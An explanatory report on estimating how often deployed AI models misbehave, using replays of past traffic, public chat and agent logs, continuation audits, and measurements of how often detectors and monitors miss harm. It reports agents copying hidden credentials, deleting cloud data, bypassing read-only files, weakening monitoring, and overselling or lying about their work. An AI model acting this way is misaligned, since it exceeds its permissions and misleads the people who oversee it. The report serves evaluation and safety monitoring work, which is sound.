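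This is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But the finding about prefixes covers only a small change, from GPT-5.2 conversations in December and January to GPT-5.4 conversations in March, in the same chat product. Traffic shifts even when the model stays the same. In the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated system prompts during those weeks. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

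OpenAI has since changed how it uses the method. In the system card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it warned that its estimates probably had a meaningful bias, because replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic did not reproduce the real rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol in July, OpenAI compared simulations of two models, so that any bias common to both would cancel out. It forecast, for example, a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. This works only if the simulated environment distorts both models' behaviour equally, which it might not do when the new model behaves in a new way.

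The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. That result alone would deserve little trust after the GPT-5.4 forecast, but the environment had since improved. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic estimated the real rates across misalignment categories with a median error within a factor of 1.5, though several categories were off by more than chance would explain.

The fifth step can easily fail, as the same system card shows. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation so much that they were no longer comparable with the new measurements. It said it would prioritize making such checks possible in future.

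### How rare a behaviour the audit could find

The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT above a certain rate. The team calculated that rate from the sample size, assuming that the audit would find any new kind with at least ten cases in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted at most a 5% chance that any kind above the rate would have fewer than ten cases and so might be missed.

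Spread over ten kinds, the 5% leaves each one a 0.5% chance. If a behaviour occurs λ times on average in samples of this size, the number of cases in one sample follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. The chance of fewer than ten cases falls to 0.5% when λ is about 20. With 700,000 conversations,

threshold = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.003%,

or about 1 response in 35,000. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind, so on these assumptions any that existed were rarer than that. A product with ten million responses a day could still produce almost 300 cases a day of something just below the threshold.

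Those 700,000 conversations took place after release. For the forecast, the team had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. The figure that matters to someone deciding whether to release a model is therefore 20 / 200,000, or 1 in 10,000, by the same calculation.

The weakest part of the derivation is the assumption that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour with ten or more cases. The team did not measure this. Ten unusual responses among 700,000 are easy to overlook, or to misclassify as a kind of misbehaviour already on the list. If the audit could detect only kinds with at least 50 cases, λ would have to be about 70, and the threshold for the full sample would rise to 0.01%.

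A test of a different OpenAI monitor, which watches coding agents, suggests that unfamiliar misbehaviour is harder to recognise. OpenAI removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and ran it again on cases it had rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4. The monitor still gave 95% of them at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. Human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4.

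### The traffic left out

From their sample, Williams and colleagues left out:

- users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, which users can choose for a single conversation
- OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- the API
- Codex, the coding agent
- any conversation with a file attached

When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5.6 Sol's ChatGPT traffic, it also left out conversations that mix text with images or other media. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, and others, like the one for attachments, were made for technical reasons.

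The developer with the billing service from the start of this account would be missing from the replayed conversations, both for using a coding agent and because of the log file. Many of the highest-stakes conversations are probably missing too, because businesses connect models to their own systems through the API, and people planning something illegal have an obvious reason to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing.

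The check after release uses the same filters, so it can't reveal an error that they cause. Suppose the excluded traffic made up 30% of the total and had ten times the misbehaviour rate r of the rest. Overall prevalence would be

0.7 × r + 0.3 × 10r = 3.7r,

and a forecast of r would still match the filtered measurement perfectly. The team says as much in milder terms when it describes its figures as most representative of the filtered slice.

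### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay. One response may involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would avoid that problem, but the model could delete or leak real data.

OpenAI's answer is to have another model play the part of the tools. The experiment used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex and for which the team had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5 took over as the agent, and GPT-5.4 produced the tool results. The team gave this simulator four aids:

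1. The original session. If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including an error or a lost connection.

2. The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can execute many commands there and return the actual output.

3. A searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions, as a guide to what a given tool usually returns.

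4. Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge the prefix and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two continuations came from different agents, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which if anything should have made the judge's task easier.

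The figure depends on the judge, however. In July, OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol with that model as the judge, and the simulated session won only 42% of the time. The agent and the sessions were also new, so a sharper judge may not fully explain the lower figure. An average near 50% could also hide a small group of unconvincing sessions. Tool errors may be a weak point. A forum reply about the work by Williams and colleagues suggested that errors and other surprises make models suspect a test, and that this is why they show less suspicion in replays without simulated tools than in real use.

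In the billing example, the simulator could reproduce the permission error from the original session, and the password would be in the log. But if the original agent had stopped at the error, there would be no record of what the production database returns to someone who logs in with that password, so the simulator would have to make it up. The team notes that the original session helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path, and any dangerous action that older models did not take is on such a path.

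The simulation of GPT-5.4 on its own sessions produced rates close to the real ones, which OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". The results for GPT-5.6 Sol provide a rough check on a new model. Severe misaligned actions were more frequent in its simulation than in that of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one real session, the agent could not read some cloud files, so it searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied them to another machine, much as the agent in the billing example might use the password. In a simulation that OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misbehaviour as Sol.

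### Old conversations and new capabilities

A prefix records what someone thought was worth asking an older model, so it can reveal a new capability only if people were already asking for things the older model could not do.

Users often ask for working exploits, complete applications and proofs of open problems whether or not the model can produce them, and a replay shows what a new model does with the same requests. Calculator hacking is evidence that old inputs can bring out new behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that even public chat logs from 2023 and 2024 led GPT-5.1 to do it about as often as real use did, though errors were much larger for the categories closest to agent work. However, any question with some arithmetic in it could prompt calculator hacking.

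Replayed conversations can underestimate the risk from a new capability, because people use it more once they learn about it. In a hypothetical example, a new model is the first that can break into a company's network unaided, and 1 in 100,000 conversations with its predecessor asked for an authorised security test of that sort. In 5% of such conversations, the new model attacks a system outside the permitted scope. A replay of 200,000 prefixes would contain, on average, two of these conversations and 0.1 attacks, so the evaluator would most likely see none. Even a perfect replay would forecast a rate of 0.05 attacks in 100,000 conversations. After release, people learn what the model can do, and such requests become 100 times as common. The real rate would then be 5 in 100,000, which is higher than the observed rate of extremism for GPT-5.4.

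More prefixes would help with the small number of cases, but no quantity of old conversations shows how often people will ask for something once they know the model can do it. Stratified sampling has the same limit. Williams and colleagues accept this and say that their results are no evidence of robustness to a sudden jump in what models can do. In an earlier post, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) wrote that some unknown failures inevitably appear only under the full range of real use.

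Like any sample of traffic, a replay involves no elicitation, and users can't try again when the new model refuses a request. A single response also can't reveal an attack that takes days of work. OpenAI writes in a post on long-running agents that an evaluation should match the length of real runs as well as their distribution.

OpenAI's coding simulations depend less on old requests because, for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the prefixes came from employees who were already using a nearly finished version of the new model. These employees had had some time to learn what it could do and change what they asked of it. But they were working on an AI company's own code, so their sessions would be weak evidence of what a criminal would try first.

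## Public chat logs as a substitute for private traffic

Researchers outside an AI company can rarely replay its traffic, because the conversations are private. The best-tested substitute is WildChat, a public collection of just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected them from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their conversations.

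### Who used WildChat

In a sample of English conversations collected by Zhao and colleagues, 61.9% opened with a request for creative writing or similar help, and only 6.7% with a coding request. The researchers had expected many coding questions because they suspected that their users came largely from the IT community and from the Reddit forums where people had shared the link.

Not requiring accounts may also have attracted people with something to hide. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million conversations. Most of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual. The two logs also differ in harmless ways. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring both, reports a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.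 The topics in a public log therefore depend heavily on where its collectors found their users.

A few users can also account for a large share of one kind of request. One jailbreak prompt, Narotica, appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 users. A random sample would contain many near-copies of this prompt, so it would provide fewer independent trials than the sample size suggests.

### Random samples and hard prompts

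An evaluator who replays a random sample of WildChat with a new model can estimate how often the model would misbehave with WildChat's users. Other projects have searched the log for particular kinds of prompts. WildBench, for example, tests models on challenging tasks from real users, and WildGuard provides tools for moderating harmful requests and responses. Sheahan and Carroll say such projects curate small sets of difficult prompts to elicit specific behaviours.

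Those prompts are curated, like OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. They are useful for comparing models on hard requests, but not for estimating how common a failure is.

Even a random sample represents only the pool it came from. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof removed non-English WildChat conversations and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then randomly drew 100,000 transcripts from the rest. This was reasonable for a study of ordinary mistakes, but a safety evaluator who reused the sample would find few jailbreak attempts and might conclude that the model resists them well.

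### How well old conversations predicted new failures

OpenAI could check WildChat against real use because it has the private traffic. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT after release. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations.

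WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. This is significantly better than guessing, but someone who used it to choose between two models would pick the worse one more than a third of the time.

The companion post by Sheahan and Carroll adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and covers 19 categories of misbehaviour. Across all five models, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so the estimates are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but they would be little help to a developer deciding whether a rate had doubled.

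These results are surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. Presumably people still ask for many of the same things, and the new model's own response determines whether it misbehaves.

However, an outside evaluator might do worse than OpenAI. OpenAI ran the WildChat replays through the same safety systems as its real traffic, whereas outsiders usually have to use the API. Encarnación and colleagues found that the API and the ChatGPT website can give different answers to the same question. Williams and colleagues also caution that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models especially well, because its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models. Outsiders can't check how well it suits another company's models without the rates from that company's private traffic.

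Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning. To measure the effect, both studies repeated the grading of misaligned behaviour with the reasoning hidden. In the paper, which covered three models, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the increase was not statistically significant. In the post, which covered five, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as certain, roughly tripled. Someone who reads only the answer can often tell that a claim is wrong, but not whether the model doubted it.

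### Why short chats miss agent failures

Sheahan and Carroll consider six of their 19 categories most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. They report raw errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. A few very large errors probably account for most of that gap, because only about 5% of all estimates were off by more than a factor of 11. Such errors can happen when a behaviour is fairly common in real use but almost never appears in the replay.

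About 67% of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The averages that Zhao and colleagues report imply that a typical WildChat conversation has fewer than 2,000 tokens, a small fraction of the history that precedes a typical step in the TraceLab coding sessions.

The conversations also lack the circumstances in which these failures arise. WildChat users typed into a text box, so the prefixes contain no failed commands or half-finished repairs to a code repository. A replayed model may have tools available, but a request for a birthday poem gives it little reason to use them, and without running tests it has no results to misreport. Calculator hacking is an exception because any question involving arithmetic could prompt it.

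The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex. The 37-fold figure therefore doesn't measure how badly WildChat would predict the behaviour of a coding agent.

### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. They collected the models' responses to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses one model to create a scenario meant to elicit misbehaviour from another.

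Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 would mean an identical order. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings. This is surprising because Petri's scenarios are synthetic and test for serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining oversight, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement but don't know which is correct. One is that models share a general safety factor, so those that handle everyday requests well also behave well when the stakes are high. The other is that common failures, such as hallucination or excessive compliance, largely determine Petri's overall scores. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence of how models behave in rare, severe cases. Rescoring the Petri audits on severe misbehaviour alone would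 help to decide, since the agreement should weaken if the second explanation is correct.

Progress over time could also produce some of the agreement. If newer models do better on both measures, the rankings will look alike even if the measures have little else in common. Some points in the published Petri chart were unlabelled, and Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represented.

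The judge might also be biased towards OpenAI's models. Replacing it with one based on o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

### Newer logs, and logs of coding agents

A larger and more recent release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024 because the later data contain huge spikes in traffic, much of it not real conversation. The release is also still a log of chats, so it does little to fill the gap for agents.

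Three public datasets record real work with coding agents, but each has a different gap.

| Dataset | Size | Source | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceLab | About 4,300 sessions | 43 developers | Text of prompts, tool calls and results |
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions | Developers who installed a logging tool and published the logs | Private code, and sessions whose output the developer abandoned |
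| AgentLogs | 363,624 tasks | Public GitHub pages, without opt-in | Private code, and agents on developers' own computers |

Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these collections in *AgentLogs*. Their logs run from May 2025 to September 2026 and include prompts, tool results and failed sessions. Nearly all come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which starts each session in a fresh sandbox. A developer's own computer is likely to be messier, with old files and other people's passwords on it. Researchers can also combine sources. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) merges an earlier release of SWE-chat with chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories, for a total of 20,574 sessions.

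Measured rates of misbehavior can vary greatly with the choice of log. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat transcripts and 0.0% of transcripts from its own staff's agents. The rates of severe overselling, in which an agent makes misleading claims of success, were 1.8% and 0.1%. SWE-chat users and Transluce staff may have used different models and given their agents different work, so neither group's rates are a good estimate for a third group.

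Agent logs also go out of date quickly. According to Baumann and colleagues, the share of SWE-chat sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

### Continuing a real session

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) used SWE-chat to test agents, so they did not need access to private traffic. They cut 100 real sessions partway through and had an auditor model write the next user messages and tool results, steering each session towards one of three situations. They ran 900 audits in total across three models.

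To check realism, a judge compared each transcript with another real session and chose the more realistic one. It chose the continuations 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time, and audits that a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the comparison used continuations of only ten sessions.

In one situation, similar to the billing example, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's credentials are in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used those credentials in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. In some sessions it never ran a command that would have revealed them, so the rate may be higher in sessions where it found them.

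In another situation, the agent had to edit a read-only file. The models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When Lim and Neo added a project instruction forbidding this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions. An evaluator who lost that instruction while preparing a test could therefore badly overestimate how often an agent breaks a rule. This could easily happen with AgentLogs, whose session records often lack such instructions. The instructions may appear elsewhere in the log, but Richards and colleagues warn that they can be hard to extract.

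The study shows that outsiders can use public sessions to investigate a specific danger in a fairly realistic setting. As with V³AST-Bench, its rates don't estimate prevalence. They also don't test OpenAI's rate forecasts, which came from unsteered replays.

### Consent and privacy

Asking for consent protects users but changes what a log represents. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with SWE-chat, which is missing abandoned sessions. Its recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

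Richards and colleagues avoided much of this bias by collecting logs without asking developers. They point out that GitHub's policies allow people to collect public data. They removed users' names and email addresses but kept their GitHub logins. The developers had worked in public, though some may not have expected anyone to put their sessions in a downloadable archive. This approach still doesn't cover private company code, where a dangerous mistake might do more damage.

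Removing sensitive text can also remove the source of danger that an evaluator wants to study, such as the password in the billing example. Baumann and colleagues rightly delete credentials, such as database logins, before releasing SWE-chat, since a working password could let a stranger into someone's systems. An evaluator could insert a fake password, but the model might then recognize the test. In one of Lim and Neo's audits, Kimi K3 wrote that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

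Sheahan and Carroll suggest that AI developers check public datasets, gathered with consent, against their private traffic, as OpenAI did with WildChat. A developer could publish the size of the errors without releasing any private conversations. Outsiders would then know roughly how much to trust a public log, although they would still have to rely on the developer to report the private rates accurately.

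## How often detectors miss harm on real inputs

Measuring harm in a log of real conversations requires finding the harmful ones. There are too many transcripts for people to read, so companies and researchers leave most of the search to detectors and model graders. Developers usually measure a detector's recall on a labelled set, in which people have already marked each item as harmful or harmless. Deployment traffic has no such labels, so a detector's misses there are harder to count.

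Recall may be lower in deployment because the traffic contains kinds of input that the labelled set lacks. It may also be lower because harm is much rarer in traffic. Most detectors score each input and flag those above a threshold. Suppose that, on a test set where half the items are harmful, a detector catches 85% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones. In a million real turns, of which 1,000 are harmful, the same threshold would produce 850 correct flags and almost 150,000 false ones. That is too many for a review team to read, so the developer would have to raise the threshold, and the detector would then catch fewer than 850 of the harmful turns.

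### Reviewing only what the detector flags

People who check a detector on real traffic normally read the cases it flagged. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, mainly looked at coding-agent cases that its monitor had rated as severe. This measures *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are really harmful. It can't measure *recall*, the share of harmful cases that are flagged, because nobody reads the cases the detector missed. If a detector started to miss more, reviewers would see fewer harmful cases and might conclude that the traffic had become safer.

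Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 turns and flags 1,000, of which reviewers find 800 harmful. To estimate recall, they also have to read some of the 999,000 turns that the detector passed. They read 10,000 of these, chosen at random, and find 2 harmful ones. At that rate, the unflagged turns contain about 200 misses, so

recall = 800 / (800 + 200) = 80%.

This estimate rests on only two cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 7.2 harmful turns per 10,000. The total number of misses could be anywhere from about 24 to 720, and recall from 53% to 97%. Even if the reviewers had found no harmful turns, by the rule of three there could still have been as many as about 300 misses, and recall could have been as low as 73%. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, they would have to read roughly a third of the million turns.

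A company could avoid this work by reporting a more flattering number. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, without defining it. In the example, the detector classifies 99.96% of turns correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. Wei, Zufall and Jia argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) that platforms should report precision and recall instead. They built a filter from ten keywords and applied it to 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but missed two-thirds of the toxic comments.

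### Reading more cases near the threshold

Reviewers can narrow the range by reading more of the turns that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common. This is a form of stratified sampling. Suppose they read the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged turns and find 180 harmful ones. They also read 10,000 of the other 994,000 at random and find none, so that group probably contains at most about 300. Recall is then between

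800 / (800 + 180 + 300) ≈ 63% and 800 / (800 + 180) ≈ 82%.

Using the 5,000 extra reviews on randomly chosen turns would probably have found one more harmful turn and narrowed the range only to about 58–95%.

Wei and colleagues tested this approach on their keyword filter, using a separate classifier to sort the comments by score. The best version needed about half as many human labels as random sampling. A poor classifier would make the method less efficient but would not bias the result, because people label a random sample from every score range. However, 4.1% of the comments that passed their filter were toxic, about 200 times the rate of misses in the example. Reviewers would need many more labels to measure a rate as low as the example's.

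Reading more turns near the threshold wouldn't raise the lower end of the range, because the lower end depends on the 994,000 turns with low scores. These could include harmful turns that the detector scores as clearly harmless, perhaps because they are in a language missing from its training data. If there were 250 such turns, true recall would be 65%, but reviewers who had read only the turns near the threshold would report 82%. A random sample of 10,000 low-scoring turns would have an 8% chance of containing none of the 250.

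### Toxic messages to a chatbot

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on messages to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The researchers drew a random sample of conversations from two weeks in spring 2023 and used only the first message of each. They removed very short messages, most non-English ones and personal details. About 7% of the final 10,166 messages were toxic.

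| Detector | Precision | Recall | Share of jailbreak attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Perspective, a widely used commercial tool trained on user comments from sites such as Wikipedia, missed 97% of the toxic messages. Nine in ten of its flags were correct, so reviewing only the flags would not have revealed the problem. HateBERT caught most of the toxic messages but raised about 15 false flags for every correct one.

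Lin and colleagues trained the same language model, RoBERTa, separately on several datasets to see how much the training data mattered. The model caught 15.9% of toxic chatbot messages after training on tweets labelled for hate speech, and 68.7% after training on other messages from ToxicChat. After training on six older datasets combined, it caught 37.2%. After training on one older dataset, of sentence openings from web text, it caught 67.5%, but only 37% of the messages it flagged were toxic.

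Perspective's result also depends heavily on the threshold, and the 2.7% is for the recommended threshold of 0.7. In a trial of 720 messages, a threshold of about 0.04 would have missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages, but would also have flagged around 40% of all messages. Perspective's scores were therefore useful, but the recommended threshold was poorly suited to this traffic.

To save work, Lin and colleagues treated 4,668 messages below that low threshold as harmless instead of labelling them by hand, and calculated recall only on the messages that people had labelled. Perspective would have missed any toxic messages among the 4,668, so its true recall may be lower than 2.7%.

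These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Newer detectors for chatbots do well on labelled test sets. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of about 83 to 85 out of 100 for four leading detectors. OpenAI's 2023 tool scored 20.6 on ToxicChat, but the test sets differ, so the scores can't be compared directly. The newer scores also don't measure how much harm the detectors miss in current traffic.

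More recent evidence also supports the finding that recall can fall sharply on a different kind of input. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Meta's detector Llama Guard 3, which flagged 85% of harmful items in a curated set but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. It wrongly flagged about a tenth of harmless items in both tests. The 54% figure is rough because it appears to rest on 35 attacks, and both sets consist of curated inputs.

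### Clusters of conversations with too few flags

Anthropic looked for misses in its own traffic with Clio, a system that groups similar conversations so that analysts can study how people use Claude without reading them all. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how they used it to check the company's safety classifiers:

1. Take a random sample of conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai.

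2. Have a model summarise each conversation, then group similar summaries into clusters.

3. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation is, from 1 to 5.

4. For each cluster, compare the average rating with the share of conversations that the safety classifiers flagged.

A cluster with a high rating and few flags probably contains harmful conversations that the classifiers missed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages don't measure recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have been harmless.

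Across clusters, the ratings and the flag rates had a correlation of 0.71, so the classifiers tended to flag a larger share of conversations in the more worrying clusters. But the correlation doesn't measure how much they missed. If a classifier missed a third of the harmful conversations in every cluster, its flag rate could still correlate perfectly with the true rate of harm.

The comparison also treats Claude's ratings as correct. In a check on 200 conversations, Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. But Anthropic's automated tools had already flagged half of those conversations, so the check may have included few of the harmful conversations that those tools miss. If Claude and the classifiers both missed a kind of harm, the cluster of conversations containing it would look safe on both measures.

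Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is also unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They add that a missed conversation doesn't mean the user obtained anything harmful, since Claude may have refused. The results therefore measure how well the detectors work, not how often Claude behaves harmfully or what it can do. The percentages are for the classifiers Anthropic used in 2024, which it may have improved since.

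### Deepfakes in circulation

The same problem affects detectors of deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI. Researchers have often tested these detectors on fakes made for testing. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that people came across in 2024 and suspected of being fake. Most of it came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. The set contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites in 52 languages.

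They tested open-source detectors on this material and compared the results with those on each detector's original test data. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Medium | AUC, original tests | AUC, circulating media | Recall, original tests | Recall, circulating media |
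|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 99% | 50% |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 95% | 51% |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 94% | 29% |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 67% | 99.9% |

UFD's recall rose only because it labelled almost everything fake. Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though their figures for the three video detectors give a drop of about 41%. Even a 41% drop is worse than it sounds, because a detector that loses half of a perfect AUC does no better than chance.

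Commercial detectors did better. The best detector for each medium had a recall of 77% for video, 84% for audio and 71% for images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers labelled some recordings as fake only if there were audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

The open-source video detectors did worse on clips that appeared to come from newer video generators, clips in which only some faces were fake, and clips in which something other than a face had been altered. Further training on part of the new material sometimes helped a lot. For example, it raised AASIST's AUC from 0.43 to 0.91, which suggests that unfamiliar material caused much of the original failure.

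However, the set is not a random sample of what circulates online. People submitted items they found suspicious or hard to judge, so the set is probably harder than ordinary media. But it also lacks fakes that fooled everyone, because nobody would have submitted them. The researchers left out items they couldn't label with confidence, and excluded a file from a detector's results if the detector couldn't process it. A platform would still receive files its detector couldn't process, and letting them through would lower its real recall.

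Later studies support the main result, but one found that part of the gap between open-source and commercial image detectors came from tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) used better training settings for the approach behind UFD. The resulting detector classified 81% of the images correctly, 18 percentage points more than in the original study and almost as many as the best commercial detector, at 82%.

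*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018. Paid detectors did better than academic and government ones, but all had difficulty with real cases. A review of the field in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) still describes a gap between standard tests and circulating media.

*DF26* (2026) tested detectors on videos of people speaking in public, made with seven setups using modern generators. Several detectors performed close to chance, including some that had scored highly on an older set. A detector could do well on one generator's videos and worse than chance on another's, so an average score could mask a complete failure on one generator. The researchers made the videos for the test, so the results show that new generators cause detectors to miss fakes even in clean footage, but they don't show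 how many fakes detectors miss online.

### Causes of the misses

#### Unfamiliar wording or language

Toxic comments on social media tend to state a view directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. The jailbreaks in ToxicChat also surrounded the request with harmless-looking text. A detector trained on comments has few examples of either. A change of language can also reduce accuracy. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, even the detectors with additional training were about 7 points less accurate on non-English audio than on English. ToxicChat is more than 99% English, so it can't show how much worse text detectors do in other languages.

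Unfamiliar text can also cause false alarms. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes flagged the combat statistics of monsters from *Dungeons & Dragons*, a fantasy game.

#### Harm spread over many turns

Some harm is visible only when a reader compares messages. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They used a program to generate test conversations with five to nine user turns, then had people review the transcripts. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A grader has to check the allergy against the cart to judge the agent's reply.

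In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the system's automatic pass-or-fail check failed none of the conversations. In another batch, it caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that problems are harder to catch when they involve more of the conversation. They support this with case studies and rough ratings such as "low" and "very low", not with measured recall for each kind of problem.

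Another, simpler explanation for the zero is that the pass-or-fail check ignored the scores from the model grader that read the transcripts. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader's notes described a suspected fault in 125. The grader also had no category for mistakes with carts or confirmations, so it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". The developers could have caught more problems by using the grader's notes.

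Harm can also be spread across accounts. Using Clio, Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The accounts were working together to produce spam, but no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a detector that checks one conversation at a time would have had nothing to flag.

#### Harm in a file or a translation request

When harm is in an attachment or a tool result, the user's own message may be innocent. This is true of the attacks in AgentDojo and of the billing example, where the password is in a log file. A detector that reads only the user's message cannot catch such cases. A detector that reads the whole input may still miss them if it was trained mostly on short, openly harmful requests.

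In translation requests, too, the harmful text comes from somewhere else and the user only asks for it in another language. Whether passing such a request counts as a miss depends on the company's rules. Anthropic's rules prohibited translations of sexually explicit text, so its classifiers made an error when they passed them. OpenAI's policies permit translating text with disallowed content, so the same decision could be correct under those policies.

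#### Different definitions of harm

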